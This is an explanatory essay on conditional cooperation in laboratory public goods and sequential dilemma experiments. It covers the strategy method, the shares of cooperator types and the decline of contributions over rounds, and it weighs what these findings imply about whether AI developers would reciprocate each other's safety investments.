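# Conditional cooperation in laboratory experiments and what it implies for reciprocity in AI safety

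## The public goods game and the question it raises about AI safety

In a public goods game, each member of a small group decides how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Economists use the game to model benefits that people share but pay for individually, such as clean air or a radio station funded by donations. Under the usual rules, a player always earns more by keeping the money. Yet many players contribute, and many of them contribute more when they see or expect others doing the same. Economists call this conditional cooperation. But when players cannot punish each other, contributions usually fall from round to round.

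This matters for AI policy because a company or government that builds advanced AI can lower the risk from its systems by giving up money, time or capability. Whatever it gives up for this purpose is its safety effort. It may hesitate to make that effort if it expects its rivals to press ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) discusses that worry in connection with a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the most advanced development until safety research catches up. Heads of rival companies voiced support, which requires less of them than slowing down would. If developers and states behaved like the players in the laboratory, one developer's visible effort would draw effort from the others, which gives some grounds for hope. Reciprocity in this sense means responding to others' safety effort with effort of the same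 kind, and making none when they make none.

### The standard game

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used a version that serves well as the reference case. They recruited 140 students in Zurich, put them into anonymous groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens, which they later exchanged for Swiss francs. A player could keep any number of the tokens and contribute the rest to a "project". Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, the contributor included. A player's earnings were therefore:

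earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of all four players

If all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player receives 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps the original 20, so the group does much better when everyone contributes. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute in full, the pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end up with 24 each, while the fourth player has 44, made up of 24 from the pot and the 20 he or she kept.

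The same arithmetic covers every case in which players contribute all or nothing:

| Number of the other three who contribute all 20 | Earnings from keeping all 20 | Earnings from contributing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 | 16 |
| 2 | 36 | 24 |
| 3 | 44 | 32 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. This is because the marginal return, the amount a player gets back from each token he or she contributes, is 0.4, so the player loses 0.6 per token. The other three players together gain 1.2 from each token contributed, which brings the group's return to 1.6.

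Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, show that the game poses a dilemma when the marginal return is between 0 and 1 and the group return, which is the marginal return times the number of players, exceeds 1. If the marginal return were above 1, a selfish player would contribute everything, and private and common interest would not conflict. If the group return were below 1, contributing would lose the group money. Experimenters choose different values within these limits. Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, used three players and a marginal return of 0.5, for a group return of 1.5.

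Economists call the game linear because each token adds the same amount to the common benefit, however many tokens the pot already holds. Threshold games differ in that the group gets the benefit only if its contributions reach a set sum.

Players who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, whether the others contribute a lot or a little. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. A player who contributes nothing whatever the others do is a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter began each session only after every participant had correctly answered ten questions about the rules and incentives, yet they classed only 23 percent of their players as free riders, against 55 percent as conditional cooperators.

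### One round or many, the same group or a new one

In a one-shot game the group plays a single round, so nobody can contribute in the hope of a return favour. Repeated play makes return favours possible, but when the number of rounds is known, the standard prediction is still that selfish players contribute nothing in any round. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, sets out the reasoning. In the last round a selfish player contributes nothing, as in a one-shot game. Everyone can foresee this, so a contribution in the second-to-last round cannot encourage others to contribute later, and a selfish player contributes nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

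That reasoning assumes that each player is sure the others are selfish and clear-headed. A player who doubts this may do better by contributing in the early rounds, to keep the others contributing, and stopping shortly before the end. If the game has no known last round, players cannot reason backward from it, and the threat of retaliation can make contributing profitable.

So a contribution in a repeated game may come from a wish to do one's part or from a calculation about later rounds. Andreoni tried to separate the two. In one room, a computer reassigned 20 players, the Strangers, to new groups of five after each of ten rounds. In the next room, 15 players, the Partners, stayed in the same groups throughout. Only the Partners had anything to gain from building up goodwill, so if calculation explained the contributions, they should have given more. Over two runs of the experiment, they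 gave less, averaging 16.6 of their 50 tokens against 20.7 for the Strangers.

Later comparisons had mixed results. Andreoni and Croson counted five in which fixed groups contributed more, four in which reshuffled groups contributed more, and four with no difference. Calculation about later rounds is unlikely to explain everything people contribute. Reshuffling also only approximates one-shot play. In Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions, which reshuffled the groups after every round, any two players had a 72 percent chance of meeting again at some point, although they could not have recognised each other.

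The clearest evidence that people match others' contributions for reasons other than gain comes from one-shot games, where there are no later rounds to gain from. AI developers, however, are a fixed group, since they are few, know each other by name and expect to compete for years. If two developers matched each other's safety effort, they could be doing so for future gain or for other reasons.

### In what sense safety effort is a contribution

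*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development as testing systems for safety and security, studying their likely social effects before release, dropping projects that turn out to be too dangerous, and delaying a release until the evidence is good enough. This work takes money, staff and time, and the delay hurts a company wherever the first to market gains a lasting advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, and present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic cases.

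A developer bears these costs alone, but others share the benefits. The central argument of *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is that companies cannot capture the full benefit of safety, so both companies and states are tempted to rely on the efforts of others. The benefit is most clearly shared when safety work prevents an accident that would harm everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's mathematical model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at its own pace. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, so a leader that slows down protects its rival as well as itself.

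Smaller accidents caused by a careless company can also harm careful ones. A customer harmed by one company's product may come to distrust AI products in general, and Askell and colleagues note that unsafe releases can bring burdensome regulation on a whole industry.

Much of the harm would fall outside the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points to harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and to victims who are neither customers nor developers, such as people depicted in fake intimate images. In the laboratory, the four players share the entire benefit of the pot, but when a developer prevents harm to outsiders, it and its competitors may gain nothing.

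Other safety work benefits the developer directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use chatbots to serve customers. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has its own reasons to pay for safety training. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit. The company that supplies the underlying language model may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not reflect all the gains it creates. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures but not catastrophes.

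Safety work also brings a company other private gains. Customers may pay more for a product they know to be safe, and courts may make a negligent company pay damages. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety research, such as work on reliability, also improves the product.

In the game's terms, a developer's private gains from testing raise its marginal return. Suppose that for each dollar a developer spends on testing, it saves 50 cents through fewer failures in its own products and gains 10 cents as its share of a lower common risk. Its return is 0.6, and the spending counts as a contribution in the game if the total gain to all developers exceeds a dollar. If the developer instead saved $1.20 on its own products, it would spend the dollar whatever its rivals did. Two developers that both tested for this reason would appear to be reciprocating, even though each was testing only to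 save money on its own products.

A large enough common danger can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is high, two firms interested only in profit will not both race at full speed in equilibrium (where neither gains by changing course alone). There is an equilibrium in which they hold back, even without goodwill. The dilemma of the public goods game concerns only effort that costs a developer more than the developer gets back from it.

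### The argument in four premises

The claim that safety effort would be mutual already appears in the AI literature. OpenAI, where Askell and her co-authors then worked, summarised their paper as saying that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will too. In the paper, a developer considers the probability *p* that its rival will cooperate, and cooperates if doing so has a higher expected payoff than refusing.

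We can apply that rule to the standard game by treating the other three players as a bloc that contributes everything with probability *p* and nothing otherwise. Contributing then earns 32*p* + 8(1 − *p*) tokens on average, and keeping the tokens earns 44*p* + 20(1 − *p*). Keeping them earns 12 tokens more for every value of *p*, so confidence in the others raises what a player expects to earn but never makes contributing more profitable.

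Confidence can change the decision only if the payoffs differ from these, there are later rounds to consider, or the players want something besides money. The experiments on conditional cooperation address the last possibility, and suggest that many people want to do their part if others do theirs. Using this finding to predict what AI developers will do requires four premises.

1. Many people contribute more to a shared benefit when others contribute, or when they expect others to.
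2. The games in which people do this resemble the situation of competing AI developers.
3. Developers and states can see enough of each other's safety effort to respond to it.
4. Firms and states respond to one another as individuals do.

If all four hold, developers and states would answer a rival's observed safety effort with effort of their own.

The experiments directly test only the premise about individuals. The claim that AI safety resembles the game requires that effort costs the developer more than it returns, that the benefit reaches the others, and that efforts add up. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between goods that build up from everyone's efforts, goods that depend on the weakest participant, and goods that depend on a single breakthrough, and they see elements of all three in AI safety. The consequences of contributing alone would also have to be similar. In the standard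 game, a player who does so ends up with 8 tokens and can start the next round with a fresh 20. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor.

Fischbacher and Gächter told every player the group's exact total contribution after each round. Developers, by contrast, depend on what rivals choose to publish and on what outsiders can check.

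The last premise extends a finding about students with a few francs at stake to organisations with shareholders or voters. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they say they do not believe this, since people with consciences run and staff companies. If a company really did care only about profit, it would have no wish to do its part, and the laboratory evidence about such wishes would not apply to it.

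The conclusion leaves open who would move first and whether the response would be as large as the step that prompted it. A company that met a rival's ten-week delay with a one-week delay would still be reciprocating. Reciprocity can also work against safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes countries that face a harder choice about safety measures when they believe others are not adopting comparable ones. If one of the premises fails, the experiments on conditional cooperation no longer give a reason to expect developers to match each other's effort, though developers might still do so out of calculation.

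The argument also implies that reciprocity among developers should fade without sanctions, since contributions in the laboratory usually decline when nobody can punish free riders. This less hopeful prediction, like the hopeful one, depends on laboratory results applying to the industry. Someone who rejects the hopeful prediction because companies are not students in an experiment cannot cite the students' declining contributions as evidence that cooperation between companies will break down.

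## What conditional cooperation is and how it is measured

Whether someone is a conditional cooperator depends on how their contribution changes with what the others contribute, or are expected to contribute, so a single contribution is not enough to identify one. We need the player's whole contribution schedule, which lists how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution of the others. Here are parts of three invented schedules for the standard game.

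| Average contribution of the other three | Ana contributes | Ben contributes | Carla contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 15 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Ana is a conditional cooperator. Her matching is imperfect, since she adds only 4 tokens for every 5 that the others add.

Ben is an altruist who wants the group's pot to be well filled, so he gives most when the others give little. Simon Gächter argues, in a survey passage quoted in the blog post *interesting research on 'conditional cooperation'* (2008), that pure altruists would give less on learning that others already give. Many people in experiments give more instead. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that other theories predict a flat schedule, in which a person gives the same amount however much the others give. If the others average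 10 tokens, Ana and Ben both contribute 8, and someone who watched only that round could not tell them apart.

Carla's column for a single round contains only zeros, which makes her a free rider, but she might still contribute in a repeated game. She could play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying whatever the other player did in the previous round. This would look like conditional cooperation, but Carla would be doing it only for what she could gain in later rounds.

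Ana may also dislike unequal outcomes. The pot pays every player the same, so each token a player contributes less than the others brings a net gain of 0.6 tokens and puts that player one token further ahead of them. Anyone who minds being a token ahead more than losing 0.6 of a token will therefore match the others in full. Alternatively, Ana may be following a norm, such as doing one's share when others do theirs. Both motives produce rising schedules in the standard game, and the term "conditional cooperation" refers to this pattern, whatever the motive.

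### The strategy method

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a way to obtain whole schedules with real money at stake. They adapted the economist Reinhard Selten's strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. The 44 players were Zurich students in their first two semesters, none of them in economics. They played the standard game in groups of four and knew they would play it only once.

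Each student made two decisions without knowing what the others had chosen. The first, the unconditional contribution, was how many of the 20 tokens to put into the pot. For the second, the student filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average contribution of the other three, rounded to whole tokens, from 0 to 20. In each row, the student entered how much he or she would contribute if the others averaged that amount.

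After everyone had finished, one participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member's contribution was taken from their table, while the other three contributed their unconditional amounts. In the paper's worked example, those three contribute 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The fourth player's table lists a contribution of 5 tokens for that average, which brings the pot to 23. Each player receives 9.2 tokens from the pot, leaving the first three with 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2 tokens and the fourth with 24.2.

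The die gave students a reason to answer honestly. Each student had a one-in-four chance that the table would set their contribution, and any row could be the one used. The row depended only on the others' unconditional contributions, so nothing the student entered could change it. If the row was used, a free rider who had entered 5 tokens to look generous would lose 3 tokens, and a conditional cooperator who had entered 0 would take advantage of people who had contributed.

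The table also rules out tit-for-tat, because there was no later round and nobody would see the table and respond to it. Fischbacher and colleagues could therefore take a rising schedule as a sign that the student was willing to cooperate conditionally. The unconditional contribution is harder to interpret, because someone might give to get the fourth player to contribute more. This seldom pays in a group of four. If the fourth player matches the average exactly, three extra tokens from one player bring in one more from the fourth, and the four tokens return only 1.6 to the player who gave three. In a group of two, a first mover whose partner matches exactly always comes out ahead, because each token contributed brings in a second and so returns twice the marginal return, which is more than 1 in any two-player dilemma.

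People may react to real partners differently from how they fill in a table, so it matters whether the tables predict behaviour. Fischbacher and Gächter had students fill in the table and also play ten ordinary rounds, in which they stated how much they expected the others to give. The students' contributions correlated with what their tables predicted for those expectations. Expectations also affected contributions beyond what the tables predicted, which suggests that the tables understate how much people respond to one another.

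### The types and their shares

Of the 44 students in the 2001 experiment, 22 were conditional cooperators. Only four of these matched the others' average exactly in every row, and most of the rest gave less. Only 11.9 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were above the others' average. Thirteen students, about 30 percent, entered zero in all 21 rows and so counted as free riders. The paper's abstract rounds this to a third. Six more, whom economists call hump-shaped or triangle contributors, roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more. The last three fitted none of these patterns.

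Later experiments produced a similar ranking, though the shares varied. Among Fischbacher and Gächter's students, 12 percent were triangle contributors and 10 percent followed no clear pattern. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy ran the same game at a British university (*The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, 2022), and Eichenseer and Moser ran it online with Americans who regularly do small paid tasks (*Conditional cooperation*, 2019).

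| Experiment | Players | Conditional cooperators | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, Zurich | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, Zurich | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| Fallucchi and colleagues, Norwich | 148 | 53% | 22% |
| Eichenseer and Moser, United States, online | 232 | 79% | 14% |

The broadest check is *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018), a review that pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others gave. *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) provides a rough average share by combining the review's samples with those of two other papers. Conditional cooperators averaged 59 percent across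 20 samples from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies and 51 percent across five samples from elsewhere, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper's figures for free riders are 12 and 21 percent, respectively, but its text contradicts these figures on which group has more.

These shares depend partly on how researchers define the categories. Thöni and Volk found that the replications had not always applied the same criteria, and they proposed a common rule. As Weber and colleagues apply it, a player counts as a conditional cooperator if the correlation between their own contributions and the others' is at least 0.5. A player who gives 1 token when the others average 10 or less, and 2 tokens when they average more, has a correlation of about 0.87 and so counts as a conditional cooperator despite contributing almost nothing.

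Fallucchi and colleagues also took account of amounts. They assigned each schedule to the closest of five typical ones: giving nothing, giving half the others' average, matching that average, giving a constant 10 tokens, or giving all 20. Of the 44 students in the 2001 study, 43 percent were closest to giving nothing, while 30 percent were free riders in the strict sense. Another 20 percent were closest to half-matching and 27 percent to full matching. People's actual schedules are far more varied than any set of types. The 551 people in an earlier analysis by the same three economists had submitted 397 different schedules, of which only all zeros and exact matching were at all common.

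### Other countries and the general population

Most of this evidence comes from students in rich Western countries. To see whether it held elsewhere, Weber and colleagues gave the table to students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. They chose Morocco and Turkey because World Values Survey answers suggested that both were culturally distant from the other two. Conditional cooperation was the most common type in all four countries, and its share did not differ significantly between them. But the response was weaker in Morocco and Turkey, where average schedules rose less steeply. Fewer students there matched exactly in every row (6 of 166, compared with 22 of 194 in the United States and Britain).

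American and British students nevertheless contributed more in their unconditional decisions, mainly because they expected the others to contribute more. Ana, for example, gives 4 tokens if she expects the others to average 5, and 12 if she expects them to average 15, although her disposition is the same in both cases. Different expectations may also explain a result from Norwich. Fallucchi and colleagues found schedules there much like those in Fischbacher's experiments, but the people who matched others' contributions most closely made unconditional contributions of 6.1 tokens on average, against 10.2 in the earlier experiments. Fallucchi and colleagues did not ask the players what they expected, so this explanation remains a guess.

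*Measuring conditional cooperation* (Herrmann and Thöni, 2009) found that the share of conditional cooperators in Russia was close to the Swiss share, although the mix of other types differed. Weber and colleagues also cite comparable results from Vietnam, Colombia and Ethiopia. The Ethiopian participants belonged to groups that manage community forests, and the groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. This is one of the few results linking the table to a shared good outside the laboratory, though the correlation does not show that conditional cooperators were the reason.

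Students are also younger and better educated than most people. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, used representative samples of adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States, 7,236 people in all. Their version of the table had 11 rows, because players started with 10 units of money, and they summarised each schedule by how steeply it rose instead of sorting people into types. The same people played a trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. People with steeper schedules returned more, especially after receiving small amounts, but the best predictor of what people returned was how much they gave to a stranger who could do nothing for them.

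### Why people match

The standard game cannot separate the motives behind a rising schedule, so Fallucchi and colleagues changed the payoffs. Their 148 players filled in tables for the standard game and three new versions. In the new versions, each further token a player kept was worth less than the one before, so even a selfish player would gain by contributing something. The selfish contribution was 7 tokens in one version, whatever the others did. In another it fell from 9 tokens to 4 as the others gave more, and in the last it rose from 4 to 11.

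These versions distinguish people who copy others mechanically from people who understand what copying achieves. In the version where the selfish choice is always 7 tokens, a mechanical copier gives 3 if the others average 3, although giving 7 would leave everyone, including the copier, better off. If the others average 15, a player who gives 15 instead of 7 gives up earnings to benefit the group.

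In the standard version, 27 percent of the players matched the others closely. When the payoffs changed, these players typically followed the others' contributions only above the selfish amount. If the others gave less than that, these players still gave the selfish amount, because copying a low contribution would have cost everyone money. Matching only where it made the group better off is hard to explain if they were merely confused about the rules. The finding comes from about 40 people at one university.

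Fallucchi and colleagues compared three explanations for the players' behavior. One was warm glow, the pleasure people may take in giving as such. It would have to be absent up to the selfish amount and then set in at exactly that point in three games with different payoffs, which would be a strange coincidence. Another was the dislike of unequal outcomes. Someone who strongly minds both being behind and being ahead would also copy low contributions, and the typical close matcher did not. But this doesn't rule out a dislike of inequality, because by their own equations a player who minds being ahead but not being behind would produce the observed pattern.

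They prefer an account in which the others' average sets a norm and falling short of it is uncomfortable. A player who gives less than the others then values the outcome at:

earnings − *ρ* × (others' average − own contribution)²

Here *ρ* measures how strongly the player feels the norm, and giving more than the average carries no penalty. In the standard game, the player gains 0.6 for each token held back, while the discomfort grows with the square of the shortfall, so the best choice is to give 0.3/*ρ* fewer tokens than the others. With *ρ* = 0.1, the player gives 3 fewer. Once *ρ* exceeds 0.6, the discomfort of holding back even one whole token outweighs the gain, and the player matches the others exactly. The formula fits close matchers better than partial ones because it implies a constant gap, whereas partial matchers typically give about half of what the others give, so their gap widens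 as the others give more.

The partial matchers, who made up 22 percent of the players in the standard version, were also less consistent. In two of the other three versions, their schedules were statistically indistinguishable from those of players who maximised their own earnings. So a large share of the players who look conditionally cooperative in the standard game may look selfish when the payoffs change.

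### The same person in a different game

Eichenseer and Moser had their 232 participants play a second game, a sequential prisoner's dilemma. One player chooses to send or keep, and the other sees that choice before making the same decision. If both send, each gets 20 points, and if both keep, each gets 10. If only one sends, that player gets nothing and the other gets 30. A conditional cooperator sends if the first player sent and keeps if the first player kept. Conditional cooperators made up 79 percent of participants in the public goods game but only 58 percent in the dilemma, while the share of selfish players rose from 14 to 34 percent.

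Most players who changed went from conditional cooperation in the public goods game to selfishness in the dilemma. Of those who cooperated conditionally in the dilemma, 93 percent had also done so in the public goods game. But of the 78 people who were selfish in the dilemma, 44 had been conditional cooperators in the public goods game. Nearly 80 percent of close matchers cooperated conditionally in the dilemma, compared with 50 percent of partial matchers. This makes sense because someone who would like to answer 20 tokens with 10 has to choose between everything and nothing in the dilemma. Eichenseer and Moser suggest another possibility, that some players misunderstood the longer public goods task and only appeared to cooperate.

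Since the two games differ in many ways, comparing them does not show the effect of payoffs alone. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022) kept the game the same and varied only the payoffs. Each person played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas without feedback in between. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 500 points. If the second mover defected after the first mover cooperated, the second mover got 600 or 800 points and the first mover got between 20 and 180.

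Depending on the payoffs, 27 to 48 percent of 138 online workers and 28 to 48 percent of 152 Nottingham students chose the conditional strategy. In both groups, more than 70 percent changed their strategy as second mover at least once. Second movers were more likely to return cooperation when they had less to gain from refusing and when refusing would hurt the first mover more.

A selfish player who sometimes makes mistakes could produce the same pattern, because mistakes are more likely when they cost little. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 64 dilemmas per person, enough to estimate each second mover's preferences separately from random error. When the first mover had cooperated, 12 percent of second movers always took the higher payoff for themselves, and only 6 percent always returned the cooperation. Most of the others varied their answers with the payoffs.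 The estimates showed a significant positive concern for the other player's earnings in 66 percent of all second movers. Most people therefore seem genuinely willing to reciprocate, but few will do so regardless of how much they give up.

People are somewhat more consistent when the payoffs stay the same. Baader and colleagues describe a study in which people completed the public goods table three times over five months, and half of them chose the same strategy each time. In other studies, conditional cooperation in the sequential dilemma became less common with repetition.

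In Thöni and Volk's review, the share of conditional cooperators was similar across experiments with different group sizes and marginal returns, which seems to suggest otherwise. But the comparison is between different people, and all the experiments used tables with many possible amounts. With such a table, a player who faces a higher cost can halve every entry and still be a conditional cooperator, which isn't possible when the only choice is to send or keep.

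Someone who applies the share of conditional cooperators from one game to another can therefore misjudge how much cooperation will earn. Suppose a first mover in Eichenseer and Moser's dilemma assumes that 79 percent of people will return cooperation, because that is the share of conditional cooperators in the public goods game. They would expect sending to earn about 16 points on average. But only 145 of the 232 participants would have answered sending with sending, so it earned 12.5. Keeping earned 11.7, since a few participants would have sent even to someone who kept. The advantage of sending was therefore less than one point, much smaller than the 79 percent figure suggested.

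The same caution applies to AI developers. The experiments give good evidence that many people contribute more when others do, which supports the first of the four premises. But they do not show that half of all developers, or half of the people who run them, would match a rival's safety effort. Baader and colleagues' findings suggest two opposing effects. If one developer delays a release and its rival carries on, the rival may gain customers, which makes it less likely to reciprocate. But the first developer loses those customers, and people in the experiments were more willing to return cooperation when refusing would do the other player greater harm. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the safety measure, since matching a week of extra testing costs far less than matching a decision to abandon a product.

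## Why contributions fall over repeated rounds

People who play a public goods game for several rounds tend to start generously and give less as the game goes on. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* drew on 237 published games, in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percent of the players' money per round. At that rate, a group that began by contributing half its money would contribute about a quarter ten rounds later.

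Economists agree that contributions fall over repeated rounds but disagree about why. Some think most people only partly match what others contribute, so contributions shrink each round. Others think many players don't realize at first which choice earns them the most, and learn it from their earnings. The cause matters for AI safety. If it is partial matching, even companies that understood their incentives perfectly could let their safety efforts dwindle. But if students contribute mainly by mistake, their early generosity tells us little about companies that already understand their incentives.

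### Ten rounds in Zurich

The best-known argument for partial matching rests on ten rounds that Fischbacher and Gächter's students played in addition to filling in the table. In each round, the students also guessed what the other three would contribute on average, with a small bonus for accuracy. Contributions fell in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to the data drops from 7.7 tokens in the first round to 2.0 in the tenth. Expectations fell too, but almost throughout the ten rounds students gave less, on average, than they expected from the others.

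The students revised their expectations gradually. On average, they followed this rule:

expectation now = 0.12 + 0.42 × others' last contribution + 0.57 × own last expectation

A student who had expected the others to give 10 tokens and saw them give 6 would expect 8.3 in the next round. This rule was much the same in the first five rounds as in the last five. Expectations under it fall almost entirely because contributions fall, since a student who expected 8 tokens and saw 8 would go on expecting 8.

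### Why partial matching is enough

The students' tables, averaged and simplified to a straight line, give this schedule:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution

Suppose that everyone follows this schedule and expects the others to repeat what they gave in the previous round. If the group starts at 8 tokens each, roughly as the students did, the next contribution is 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or 4.4 tokens, and the three after that are 2.8, 2.1 and 1.9. The decline slows because contributions approach 0.956 / (1 − 0.425), or about 1.7 tokens, the level at which players who follow the schedule give exactly what the others give. A group that started at zero would rise towards the same level.

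No player in this calculation is a free rider, since everyone gives something in every round and gives more when the others give more. Contributions fall because, when the others give more, each player raises their own contribution by less than half of that increase. If every player matched the others' contributions exactly, a group would stay at its starting level, whether that was 8 tokens or 15.

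Free riders can still lower a group's contributions. Suppose a group has one free rider and three people who exactly match the average contribution of the others, and those three start by giving 8. Each of them sees two people giving 8 and one giving nothing, an average of 5.3, so each gives 5.3 in the next round, then 3.6, then 2.4. Contributions can therefore fall because a few people give nothing or because most people give slightly less than the others' average. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up a decline that would happen even without them.

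Real contributions fell more slowly than the average schedule implies. One reason is that expectations lag behind events. The other is that, in the ten rounds, students matched more closely than they had in their tables. Their contributions followed this equation:

contribution = −0.47 + 0.24 × amount in own table + 0.67 × expected contribution of others

The "amount in own table" is how much the student had said he or she would give if the others contributed what he or she now expects. With the average schedule in this equation, a player gives about 0.77 tokens more for each extra token expected from the others, compared with 0.425 in the tables. The next table follows three groups of identical players who all start at 8 tokens. In the last column, players use the equation above and revise their expectations by the gradual rule.

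| Round | Exact matching | Average schedule, others expected to repeat themselves | Closer matching, gradual expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The last column is fairly close to what the students did. It also shows how slowly expectations can erode. After five rounds, these players still give more than half of what they gave at the start. Someone watching only those rounds might think cooperation was holding up.

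In the first five rounds, students' contributions depended more on what they expected from others than on their own tables. In the last five, the tables mattered more. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some students gave extra early on to encourage the others, even though the groups changed every round.

### Separating expectations from willingness to give

Falling expectations and partial matching occur together, so the data alone do not show which one starts the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter therefore simulated the ten rounds with a computer player in place of each student. They kept the actual groups and started from the students' actual first-round contributions and expectations, then changed one factor at a time.

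When the simulated players contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, contributions held steady, whether players expected others to repeat their previous contributions (naive expectations) or updated their expectations by the gradual rule. When the players used the students' real tables instead, contributions fell under both assumptions. They fell much faster than the students' actual contributions with naive expectations, and followed them closely with gradual ones. The weights in the gradual rule add up to slightly less than one, which alone could explain a fall of at most 14 percent over nine rounds, while the students' contributions fell by about three quarters.

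The simulation's rules came from the same ten rounds that it reproduces, so its close fit is limited evidence. The steady contributions under exact matching are better evidence because they appear however the players form expectations.

Another version of the simulation gave every player the average schedule, to test how much differences between people matter. This change made little difference until the last rounds, when the identical players' contributions levelled off but the real students' kept falling. That final drop is relevant to Fischbacher and Gächter's claim that everyone eventually free rides. The average schedule does not lead to that outcome, because the average player gives about one token even when the others give nothing. Their claim therefore depends on the differences between people, and ten rounds were too few to confirm it.

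All these simulations treat the tables as fixed and take them to show what people want. Later experiments have questioned both assumptions.

### When conditional cooperators stop cooperating

Each Zurich student filled in the table only once, before the ten rounds in half of the sessions and after them in the other half. The tables looked much the same either way, so experience did not seem to have changed people's willingness to match others' contributions. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, asked 134 people in Trento to state their conditional choices again in every round, and reached a different conclusion.

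The experiment used a version of the sequential prisoner's dilemma in which each player had 100 tokens and could send none, half or all of them to the other, who received three times the amount sent. Before learning their roles, all participants stated how much they would send as first mover and how they would respond as second mover to each of the three possible transfers. They played each round with a new partner.

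In the first round, 67 percent chose a conditional strategy and 22 percent refused to send anything, whatever the first mover did. Over the ten rounds, many conditional cooperators switched to always refusing, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Of the 54 people who began by matching exactly, only 16 still chose that strategy most often in the last five rounds. Of the 35 who began by always refusing, 27 stayed with it.

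Pessimism about what the first mover would send cannot directly explain the decline in conditional cooperation, because participants had to say how they would respond to a full transfer even if they thought one unlikely. Expectations played some part, since people who thought others would return a full transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators themselves. But after Andreozzi and colleagues controlled for expectations, the odds of choosing a conditional strategy still fell by about a sixth each round.

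Andreozzi and colleagues think that people became less willing to reciprocate more because they learned about the game than because they discovered other people's selfishness. On this view, selfish participants returned transfers at first and then noticed that it never paid them to do so. To test whether discovering selfishness caused the change, the experimenters showed first movers in half of the sessions how their partner would have answered each possible transfer. If it had, the change should have come faster in those sessions, but it did not.

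Contributions may also have fallen because the game was about to end. Each session had only about 22 people, so partners could meet again, and some players may have cooperated strategically at first and stopped as the last round approached. The experiment does not separate this explanation from learning. Answering the same questions ten times may also have led people to reconsider choices that the Zurich students made only once.

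The earlier calculation of partial matching assumed that players' schedules never changed, and contributions settled at 1.7 tokens. If players become less willing to match others' contributions as they gain experience, contributions would end up lower than that.

### Learning what pays

A player who misunderstands the rules may think that contributing will earn them more if the others contribute too, as it would in a game where the pot yields nothing until it reaches a certain sum. This player would fill in a rising schedule like a genuine conditional cooperator, but only to earn more. Experience would correct the mistake, because a player who cuts a contribution from 10 tokens to 5 earns 3 tokens more if the others do not change theirs, and may then cut further. Burton-Chellew and West argue that this kind of learning best explains how fast contributions fell across the 237 games.

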